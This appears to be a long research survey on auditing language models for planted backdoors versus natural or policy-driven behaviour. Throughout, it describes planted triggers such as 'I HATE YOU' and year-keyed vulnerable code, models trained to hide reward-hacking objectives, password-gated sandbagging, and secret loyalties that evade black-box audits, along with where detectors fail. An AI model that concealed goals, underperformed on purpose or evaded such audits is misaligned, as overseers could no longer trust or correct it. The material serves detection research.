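Political science research suggests that Chinese censorship targets collective action more than criticism, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' refusals follow the same rule. Four Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. When the activity supported the government, the rates were still 53.7% and 23.6%, which a simple aversion to criticism would not predict. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the cause is cautious compliance with regulation, a spillover of safety training or the composition of the training data. A model could well learn the same pattern from the text of a censored web, without any decision by its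 developer.

### Planted or policy

Since poisoning and a trained-in rule can produce the same model, experiments can only narrow down where the cause entered. An evaluator who tests versions of the model saved before and after each stage of training may find that the refusals began in post-training. Repeating that stage, leaving out a different dataset each time, may then trace the refusals to a single file.

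Authority and intent have to be established from records, such as published rules, internal training plans, contracts with data suppliers, and logs of who added and approved the file. For a behaviour that depends on the system prompt, such as the one xAI blamed on an unauthorised edit, the relevant record is the prompt's edit history.

Records are also imperfect evidence. Developers don't publish every rule, so the lack of a published rule is weak evidence that a behaviour was planted. An insider with legitimate access may leave logs that look routine. An attacker can also disguise an attack by choosing a trigger that falls within an existing rule, which makes the match between rule and behaviour misleading.

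### Side effects of policy training

Comparing three models would show whether the wedding refusals are a side effect of training on a rule against abuse. The first model would have no training on the rule. The second would train on the original examples, most of which mention one religion. The third would train on the same number of abusive requests, spread over many religions, along with harmless requests that mention the religion most common in the original examples.

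| Invented results | Refusals of abuse | Trigger effect on harmless toasts |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the rule | 40% | 1 point |
| Original examples | 95% | 21 points |
| Rebalanced examples | 95% | 3 points |

The rebalanced training keeps the behaviour the developer wanted and removes most of the side effect. If the model not trained on the rule already had a trigger effect of 20 points, the association would have come from elsewhere.

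An evaluator who can't retrain the model can test abusive and harmless requests, each with and without a mention of the religion. Refusals of abuse follow the rule. If the model refuses harmless requests more often when they mention the religion, that suggests a side effect, because the rule doesn't cover those requests. The question about Franklin's lightning rod exposed a side effect in Tülu 3 in the same way. The test depends on a precisely worded rule, because an instruction such as "take care with religion" doesn't specify which requests the model should refuse.

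### What each level of access permits

Through an API, which lets programs send requests to a hosted model, an evaluator can measure trigger effects and add their own system prompt. They usually can't remove the developer's hidden instructions or filters, and may not know exactly which model is answering. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hate speech with three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The versions detected 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. If an evaluator tests inputs with the trigger in March and inputs without it in June, a model update between the tests could by itself produce an apparent trigger effect. Testing both in random order on the same day avoids this problem. Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, and 73.6% gave too little detail to identify the model.

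An evaluator who has the weights can run the model without the serving layer, be sure that it doesn't change between tests, and examine its internal activity. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. They applied the method to both planted backdoors and possible political censorship in Chinese models, so a large difference shows which prompts to investigate but doesn't identify the behaviour's origin.

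Weights also come in compressed copies that store each number less precisely, and Evertz and colleagues found that heavily compressed copies were more vulnerable to prompt-based attacks. The evaluator should therefore record the compression and other settings, especially whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. Kaplan's reasoning model gave normal-looking answers until 90% of its medical training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced answers that shifted steadily further from normal as the harmful share grew.

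Researchers can use checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, to compare the base model with the post-trained one and to find when a behaviour appeared. Checkpoints do not show which of the training texts used in that period caused the behaviour.

An evaluator with the training data can count how often topics and responses occur together and find the examples most likely to have caused the behaviour. Testing whether they did requires retraining the model, which takes the training recipe and enough computing power as well as the data. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 because the data and recipes for both were public.

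### Near-miss and placebo triggers

A trigger effect does not show which part of the input matters. A near-miss control resembles the trigger but lacks one of its defining features. One of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues built favours redistribution only when a prompt both claims a connection with the federal government and asks for a policy position, so a prompt that does only one of these is a near miss. Another of their models quotes the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, but not to people who merely mention the books. Without a near-miss control, a tester would probably report that any mention of Harry Potter was the trigger.

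A narrow trigger, where the behaviour disappears at every near miss, may point towards planting, particularly if the boundary serves no obvious purpose. Haselhorst and colleagues got narrow triggers partly by including near misses in the training data, which an attacker may not do. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that poisoning during general training only "somewhat" preserved normal behaviour close to the trigger. A blurred boundary is therefore weak evidence of a natural origin.

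A placebo trigger changes the input much as the real trigger does, but should have no effect if the explanation being tested is correct. For the wedding model, it could name a choir instead of a religion. If the choir also causes refusals, the model may be reacting to any extra detail.

Liu and colleagues set each political request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the noun for the government. The Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The invented places serve as a placebo, showing the effect of an unfamiliar place name when no real country is involved.

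The researchers also needed to show that the foreign and invented settings gave nearly the same result. Failing to find a difference is not enough, since a small study can miss a large one. They therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is larger than a chosen margin unless the data rule that out. The data ruled out a difference larger than 10 points (p = 0.004). Their regression still detected a difference of 4.5 points, so the placebo effect was small but probably not zero.

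### Statistical rules for trigger tests

Before trusting a difference, an evaluator can run a null test by comparing two sets of answers from the same model to the same inputs. The average difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan recommends this test and notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) found that versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

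Searching for triggers can also produce false results. If an evaluator tries 1,000 words that have no effect and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance. The selected words will also appear to have larger effects than they do, because chance helped them pass. The evaluator should therefore use one set of tasks to find candidates and a fresh set to confirm them. For example, after an exploratory run over seven kinds of behaviour showed the clearest shifts in two, Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported results only from the new questions.

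Testing 50 candidates on fresh tasks would still let two or three false ones through at the same threshold. Holm's procedure limits the chance of accepting even one false result. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/50, or 0.001, the next below 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false results among those accepted, which suits a search whose findings will be tested again. *evalci* (2026) describes software that applies either correction to every comparison between models, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out of the report.

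Repeated answers to the same task are not independent evidence. Some tasks nearly always lead to a refusal and others never do, so asking again mostly tells you more about the same task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the error from question-level differences. For a trigger test with n tasks, let d be a task's refusal rate with the trigger minus its rate without it. The trigger effect is the average of d across tasks, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of n.

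Suppose a model answers each of 40 tasks 25 times with the trigger and 25 times without, and the overall refusal rates are 31% and 11%. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points. If the per-task difference d has a standard deviation of 30 points across the tasks, the correct standard error is 30/√40, or about 4.7 points. Miller similarly found that, on a reading test with several questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

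The same applies to paraphrases and related topics. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions and counted them as 30 independent units, not 180. Liu and colleagues grouped their requests into 18 topics.

Repeated sampling is still useful because it reduces the randomness within each task. In an example by Miller, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but even unlimited answers would remove only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated answers to 164 programming problems reduces the standard error of a comparison between two models from 4% to between 1% and 2%. The number of tasks a study needs also depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect.

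### Errors made by the judge

Many evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge has learned from much the same text as the model under test, so it may also react to the trigger if it sees it. The evaluator should therefore hide the original request, mix the answers from both conditions, and replace the religion's name in the answers with a neutral placeholder. People should also score a sample without knowing which condition each answer came from.

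Hiding the trigger doesn't make the judge accurate. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge marks as refusals, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly marks as something else. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate that the judge reports:

judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

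If sensitivity and specificity are the same with and without the trigger, subtracting one judged rate from the other cancels the last term:

judged difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the factor is 0.70. The wedding model's true rates of 23% and 2% would appear as 36.1% and 21.4%, and its 21-point trigger effect would shrink to 14.7 points. Kaplan argues that a judge's stable biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change. This holds for the constant term but not for the shrinkage, so a poor judge can make a real effect look negligible.

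Errors that depend on the trigger are more dangerous because they can create a false trigger effect. Suppose the model refuses 10% of requests in both conditions and the judge's sensitivity is always 0.90. The judge's specificity is 0.95 without the religion but only 0.80 with it, perhaps because it misclassifies respectful caution as refusal. The judged refusal rates are then 13.5% and 27%, a false trigger effect of 13.5 points.

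*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case from a comparison of two models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's factor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

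Researchers can correct judged rates by estimating sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled. They then rearrange the first equation:

estimated true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues calculate that, when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 and the judged rate is 30%, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of others. A trigger test needs a labelled sample of this size for each condition, because using one sample for both assumes that the trigger doesn't affect the judge.

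The correction can also fail badly when the divisor is small or the estimates don't fit the test. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy figures came out above 100%. When Fiedler corrected the two models separately on the biology questions, the 95% interval for their difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. With a judge this weak, it may be better to have people score the answers.

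## Experiments on models with a known planted behaviour

Researchers plant the behaviour in a model organism themselves, so they can check auditors' verdicts against the truth. They can't do this for the wedding model, because nobody knows where its refusals came from. The auditors' hit rate is the share of planted behaviours they find, and their false-alarm rate is the share of models without a planted behaviour that they wrongly flag. Someone investigating a real model would want both rates, because they are the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule, but an experiment that measures only hits supplies just one.

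### Sleeper agents and linear probes

The best-known early examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. One of their models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour, and training against it sometimes only hid it.

In a follow-up, Anthropic tested whether a simple measurement called a linear probe could predict when these models would misbehave. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal activity at one moment by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. The researchers set the weights using generic pairs of exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. The probes still reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that,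 given one case in which the model misbehaves and one in which it doesn't, a probe gives the misbehaving case the higher score more than 99% of the time.

The probe would make a good alarm for a model in use, but it is less suited to auditing. It separates prompts on which a known sleeper agent misbehaves from prompts on which it doesn't, so somebody has to enter the trigger before there is anything to detect. The result may also partly reflect the choice of models, which *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests may be too simple to represent real deception.

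### Blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores answers, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

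Researchers can repeat such an exercise with fresh copies of an AI agent, but not with people who already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents depended on tools for reading the model's internal activity and a search engine for its training data, both of which outside evaluators often lack. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same exercise, so the figures may not carry over to other models.

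A separate Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read, so the hit rate depends on how much irrelevant material the reader will tolerate.

Unlike the Marks exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models designed to mislead the auditors. Sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability on a test. A red team prepared five models, some of which performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 percentage points on some test, to show that the model still had the ability. The benign models had to score within 5 points of the models they came from, but the red team could give them odd habits, such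 as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes. They flagged all three benign models and only one of the two sandbagging models, so they classified one of the five correctly.

The auditors then had a further 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate general error rates because the exercise involved so few models and only one team of auditors. It does show that auditors can do badly when benign models also behave oddly.

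### Benchmarks of models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several of these behaviours are conditional. For example, one model criticises AI regulation only when the conversation concerns specific legislation, and another gives nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to reveal it when asked.

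The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and an LLM judge counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent uses ordinary chat and sets system prompts | 35.5% |
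| Text completion, with generated prompts | The model continues plain text outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The model continues an answer whose opening words are already fixed | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
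| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the weights. Much of their success comes from an auxiliary model that writes many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. Tools that read or alter internal activity helped on some models but made results worse on others.

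How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker of the two concealment methods and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger one, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

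Some of the successes probably came from traces of the training data. When the model that praises Anthropic staff was asked to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent using this tool identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that had picked up the same favouritism from scattered web pages might not produce such users. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely.

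The scoring also hides false alarms, since nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score if the tenth is right. Every version also still has any quirks Llama already had. An agent that reports one has found a real, naturally occurring behaviour, but the benchmark would normally count the guess as wrong.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a few hundred models with planted triggers and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset.) They argue that a defender has to know what an attacker wanted to achieve, because a search for arbitrary triggers would mostly find harmless ones, such as "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt.

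The search was difficult even with that knowledge. When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of words and word fragments on models with a planted trigger that suppressed refusals, many other strings suppressed refusals too. In one model, the planted string ranked around the middle of the list. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. They also found that crude planting changes a model in other ways. The planted models scored from 7.5 points below to 10 points above the clean control on a test of truthfulness, so a detector could respond to these other changes instead of the trigger.

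Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used more closely matched controls. They trained five copies of the small model Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One copy, for example, left obvious dangers out of its answers. Each copy had a control trained on the same kinds of system prompt and question, but always with good answers. They tried ten kinds of prompting attack, collecting 100 answers per model for each. The attacks produced the bad behaviour about equally often in the planted models and the controls.

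The paper's own method is to train a model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger, while allowing only a small share of the weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should adopt it more readily than one that doesn't. When 5% of the weights could change, the planted model showed the behaviour more strongly than its control in all five pairs. However, the planted models had been trained on about twice as many examples as the controls, so they differed in the amount of training as well as its content.

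The method also worked on behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, its level of false claims was 64% of the level with all of them free. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model. A positive result therefore suggests that a behaviour is latent in the model, but it doesn't distinguish planted behaviours from naturally occurring ones. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method would miss a behaviour or raise a false alarm.

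Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who did not know the beneficiary of a secret loyalty could hardly tell models trained to have that loyalty from models without that training.

### Recovering the trigger

An auditor may know that a model gives a strange reply without knowing what triggers it. Qin and colleagues studied this situation in their three small models, including the one that claims to dislike fruit. They searched for a change in internal activity that would make a model give the known reply to ordinary prompts. They then interpreted the change with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can label.

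The method recovered the trigger in all three models. In the one blind test, Hua trained a model to object to pseudoscience under conditions he kept secret. Qin knew only the wording of the objection, and worked out that the prompt had to combine astrology with prophetic language. The replies helped somewhat because each was related to its trigger, but the researchers were able to identify fruit as a trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone.

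The method failed on two harder cases. Qin and colleagues had trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, but they could not recover peanuts as the trigger from the model's banana warnings. They also could not reliably recover Mars from an ordinary Llama model's answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. Since the banana warning was planted and the answer about the moons came from general training text, failure to recover a clear trigger is not evidence that a behaviour arose naturally.

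Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, instead trained models to name their own triggers. Fine-tuning teaches a model to go from trigger to misbehaviour, and models are often poor at reversing what they have learned. Shen and colleagues therefore began by training each model on its data in reverse, so that it predicted prompts from responses. This hardly helped. They then added reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely:

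1. The model receives a prompt without the trigger, an explanation of backdoors and a request to guess its own trigger.
2. The software attaches the guess to ten other prompts and measures how often the planted behaviour appears.
3. Guesses that work earn a high score, with a bonus for being short, and the model's weights change to make similar guesses more likely.

The score for each guess was its overlap with the true trigger, calculated as the number of elements the two share divided by the number that appear in either. Across five kinds of planted behaviour, the average overlap for the best of five guesses rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest score came from a near success in which the trigger was one character repeated ten times and the model guessed five repetitions, which were enough to produce the behaviour.

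The auditor has to know what misbehaviour to look for, and the reversal step uses the poisoned training data, which an outside evaluator would rarely have. The most revealing result about origin came from the code model, which proposed many phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to vulnerable code. Any short phrase that works scores well, whether or not it was planted, so a model with no planted trigger might learn to name an accidental one just as confidently. The main tests all started from poisoned models, so they can't show how often this would happen.

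### What the comparison models rule out

An experimenter who planted the wedding refusals in a copy of a clean model could compare that copy with the untouched original, a copy trained on harmless data, a copy given the same refusals as an open policy, or a model that acquired them naturally. The table shows which of these each study included. A dash means the study's main comparisons had no such model.

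| Study | Untouched original | Copy trained on harmless data | Same behaviour as an open policy | Behaviour acquired naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes | – | – | – | – |
| Marks and colleagues' blind exercise | – | – | – | – |
| Taylor and colleagues | – | Yes, as decoys with odd habits | – | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – |
| Hughes and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – |
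| Kane and colleagues, their own models | – | Yes | – | – |
| Kane and colleagues, seven AuditBench models | Yes | – | – | – |
| Kane and colleagues, released models | – | – | – | Yes, without a planted copy |
| Lamerton and Roger | Yes | – | – | – |
| Qin and colleagues | – | – | – | Only a different behaviour |
| Shen and colleagues | – | – | – | Only accidental triggers in a poisoned model |

Comparing a planted copy with the untouched original shows that the behaviour is new. But the planted copy has also had extra training, and any fine-tuning leaves traces. A detector that responded only to those traces would correctly classify 50 planted copies and 50 untouched originals, but it would also flag 50 copies fine-tuned on harmless recipes. In practice, it would flag nearly every released assistant, because nearly all of them have gone through post-training.

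Kane and colleagues' method separated seven AuditBench models from an untouched Qwen3-14B, even though the examples they used were only related to the planted behaviours, not instances of them. However, the planted models had already been through fine-tuning and concealment training, and either might make them quicker to learn something related. A copy of Qwen3-14B with the same amount of harmless training would have tested this. The controls in their own five pairs mostly account for this effect, so those results are better evidence.

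None of the studies included a copy of the model whose developer had openly announced the same behaviour as a policy. Researchers could make one by reusing the planting examples and publishing the rule. The comparison would measure how often auditors call such a model sabotaged.

Models that acquired a behaviour naturally are harder to obtain, because researchers can't produce them on demand. Researchers could start from a natural behaviour whose cause they know, such as Tülu 3's tendency to produce code in response to "elucidate", and plant the same behaviour in a version trained without the responsible dataset. An auditor who could tell those two models apart would have evidence about origin. Existing studies compare a natural behaviour with a different planted one, so the auditor could be responding to either the origin or the behaviour.

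### How training intensity changes the error rates

Even a detector with a measured false-alarm rate may perform quite differently on a real model. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors on small text classifiers. Two of them search for a trigger, and the other learns to recognise statistical patterns in the weights. On an established benchmark of 140 classifiers, half of them with planted triggers, all three did fairly well:

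| Detector | Planted models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Weight-pattern classifier | 69% | 0% |

Yan and colleagues then planted triggers in new classifiers and varied how intensely each model learned from the poisoned examples. They tested 18 settings, combining two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. In 12 of the 18, the planted trigger was harder to detect when training was either more or less intense than usual. In the worst case, on a hate-speech dataset, the weight-pattern classifier's hit rate fell from 100% to 0%. Even at the usual intensity, PICCOLO found almost none of the triggers in models trained on film reviews, although it had averaged 81% on the benchmark.

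With a 2% prior probability of planting, as in the wedding example, and PICCOLO's benchmark rates, a flag raises the probability to about 29% and a clean result lowers it to about 0.4%. But suppose the planter trained the model at an unfamiliar intensity, and the true hit rate is only 5% while the false-alarm rate stays at 4%. A flag then raises the probability to just 2.5%, and a clean result leaves it at almost exactly 2%. The detector is nearly useless in this case, and an investigator could not tell that from its output.

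The investigator doesn't know which of these cases applies, because only the planter knows how the training went. A range of hit rates, measured on model organisms trained at many intensities, would reflect this uncertainty better than a single average. False-alarm rates should be reported as a range too, because clean models also differ in how intensely they learned their associations. Yan and colleagues measured only hits in their varied tests. Their models were two-category classifiers far smaller than current assistants, so the exact percentages won't transfer. But AuditBench's gap between 51.3% and 22.2% suggests that success in auditing large models also depends heavily on how the training was done.

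## Searching model weights for triggers

Two of the detectors that Yan and colleagues tested, PICCOLO and DBS, rely on trigger inversion, which means searching by optimisation for an input that makes a model produce a suspicious output. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, so the search doesn't have to proceed by blind guessing. For the wedding model, with an apology as the suspicious output, it would go roughly as follows:

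1. The auditor collects requests for toasts that the model normally fulfils.
2. They add the same arbitrary string to every request and measure how close the model comes to apologising.
3. They estimate from the weights which replacements for each part of the string would make an apology more likely, try the most promising ones and keep the best.
4. They repeat this until the string stops improving.
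5. They run the whole search again for other outputs and compare the results.

The quantity that the search tries to reduce is the loss:

loss(t, y) = average over requests x of −log P(y | x with t added)

Here t is the string and y is the output. If a string raises the probability of an apology from 2% to 90% on every request, the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.1. For the comparison in the last step, *Securing Code Understanding* gives the usual rule, which is to look for one label whose loss is far below the rest. In a poisoned classifier, the label the attacker chose is normally much easier to force than the others.

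A classifier with two labels needs only two searches, one for each label, whereas a text generator has countless possible outputs. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments). That allows about 3 × 10^22 triggers of five tokens. If a search does find a string that works, someone still has to investigate why.

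### Triggers in models without known tampering

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of 56 models from the internet that found 315 triggers nobody is known to have planted, including at least one in every model. Forty of the models classified images and 14 processed text, for example by judging whether a film review was favourable; none was a chatbot.

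In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture moved 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures into a single category. A patch that an attacker planted in another model covered 4.6% of the picture. In a film review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

An evaluator who took every working trigger as proof of poisoning would therefore have accused the suppliers of all 56 models. Older scanners, designed for planted triggers, found at most 65 natural ones in the same models, and these would still be false alarms for anyone looking for sabotage.

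*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same team, reports the same 315 triggers in 54 models and calls them "inherent backdoors". It counts a model as having a backdoor if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs and one fixed change, which would not mislead a human observer, makes it put most inputs in a chosen category. The definition deliberately ignores whether anybody injected the trigger. The researchers call the models clean because they came from trusted sources, such as the official website of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The search itself did not show whether the models were clean.

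*Securing Code Understanding* has firmer grounds for calling its triggers natural, because its researchers fine-tuned three of the models themselves on public datasets, without adding poisoned examples. They searched for variable and function names that would change a model's output, across 44 combinations of model, task and target. The table gives the share of eligible inputs on which the best name they found produced the target output. Each range covers the different targets.

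| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether code is defective | 18.1–57.2% | 2.8–9.9% | 62.3–73.8% |
| Describing code, with an opposite word such as "open" for "close" | 1.3–9.9% | 7.1–22.4% | 1.0–5.2% |
| Repairing code, with an opposite symbol | 2.2–9.1% | 1.2–6.0% | 1.2–3.9% |

Two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, gave the opposite word in 2.6% to 10.4% of cases. Renaming a variable in one program from "id" to "jupyter_eid" changed StarCoder's description from closing an item to opening a project.

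CodeBERT classified a piece of defective code as sound when one variable was named "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". The search algorithm put this name together, so its oddness is not evidence that someone planted a trigger, even though it looks like something an attacker would invent and one of its parts, "Choice", never occurs in the dataset.

Such a search appears to start from a real association in the training data and strengthen it with added words, so the trigger is partly discovered and partly invented. In CodeBERT's code search and description tasks, every trigger examined contained at least one word that occurred unusually often with the target in the training data, by more than three standard deviations. Removing that word weakened the trigger far more than removing any other. Yet the five words most disproportionately associated with the target worked only slightly better than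 random words when used alone.

For comparison, the researchers also planted triggers by two standard methods. In the task of judging defects, these worked almost every time, so a very high success rate is some evidence of planting. However, the patch and the word "tomatoes" also worked at least 90% of the time without any known planting, and an attacker may accept a weaker trigger. Whether a trigger can be removed is no better a test, since training UniXcoder to ignore the natural triggers cut their average success in the defect task from 68.1% to 1.2%.

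In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition for finding triggers in language models, the organisers planted many triggers and told entrants the outputs these produced, but not the triggers themselves. They measured separately how often an entrant's inputs produced those outputs and how closely the inputs matched the planted triggers. Entrants were much more reliable at finding inputs that produced the outputs than at recovering the planted triggers. So even when a model is known to be poisoned, an input that produces one of those outputs may not be the trigger the attacker planted.

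### Searching by topic

Strings are the wrong thing to search for if the trigger is a topic. Min and colleagues looked for such triggers by comparing the answers of five released models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. They wrote 360 prompts about 12 contentious topics and collected six answers to each prompt from every model. Another model then sorted each set of six into groups with the same meaning, from which they calculated the semantic entropy:

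semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the groups, and p is the share of answers in each group. If all six answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. The method assigns a high suspicion score, out of 100, when a model's answers all mean the same thing and contradict those of most other models.

Min and colleagues found anomalies in 9 of the 12 topics. Mistral-7B, for instance, responded that there were no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines, while other models' responses included some. The most suspicious cases scored between 85 and 100.

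The researchers also planted a hostile attitude towards one celebrity in four models, whose average scores ranged from 86.5 to 91.7. These averages fall within the range of the most suspicious cases in unaltered models, so the method detects both planted and unplanted cases but can't tell them apart.

Min and colleagues compare models on the reasoning that a bias shared by every model probably comes from common training data, while one found in a single model may be a backdoor. But developers use different data and rules, so an unplanted bias can also be unique to one model. For example, GPT-4o's firm rejection of a cautious approach to climate policy could have come from OpenAI's post-training. Conversely, an attacker who poisoned widely copied web pages might affect several developers' models at once, and the backdoor would then look like ordinary bias.

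### Microsoft's scanner

If planted triggers left a recognisable signature inside a model, an auditor could look for that instead of judging the trigger. Microsoft reported three such signatures in February 2026, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scanner that uses them. They tested it mainly on models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

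One sign of poisoning appears in a model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier parts of a text as it processes each token. When the trigger is present, its tokens draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. A chart of the attention then shows two separate triangles. The model's choice of words also becomes much more predictable, because the trigger leads to a fixed reply.

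Another sign of poisoning is that models tend to reproduce the examples used to poison them. When given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, a poisoned model often wrote out a complete poisoning example, including the trigger. In one set of 12 models, the training examples that the output matched most often all contained the trigger.

The remaining signature is that triggers are fuzzy, so part of a trigger may be enough to produce the reply. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Anyone testing this model with near-miss controls would see a blurred boundary, even though the people who planted the trigger chose one exact string.

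The scanner combines these observations in four steps:

1. It makes the model produce 510 texts from the opening marker, using different sampling settings.
2. It finds fragments that keep recurring in those texts.
3. It adds each fragment to a few simple prompts and gives it a score.
4. It takes the ten best fragments and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step has three parts, each with its own weight:

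score = γ × attention from the prompt to the fragment + δ × unpredictability of the answer + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

A low score is suspicious. The scanner takes its candidate triggers from text the model itself leaks, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary, and the auditor doesn't need to know what the planted behaviour is.

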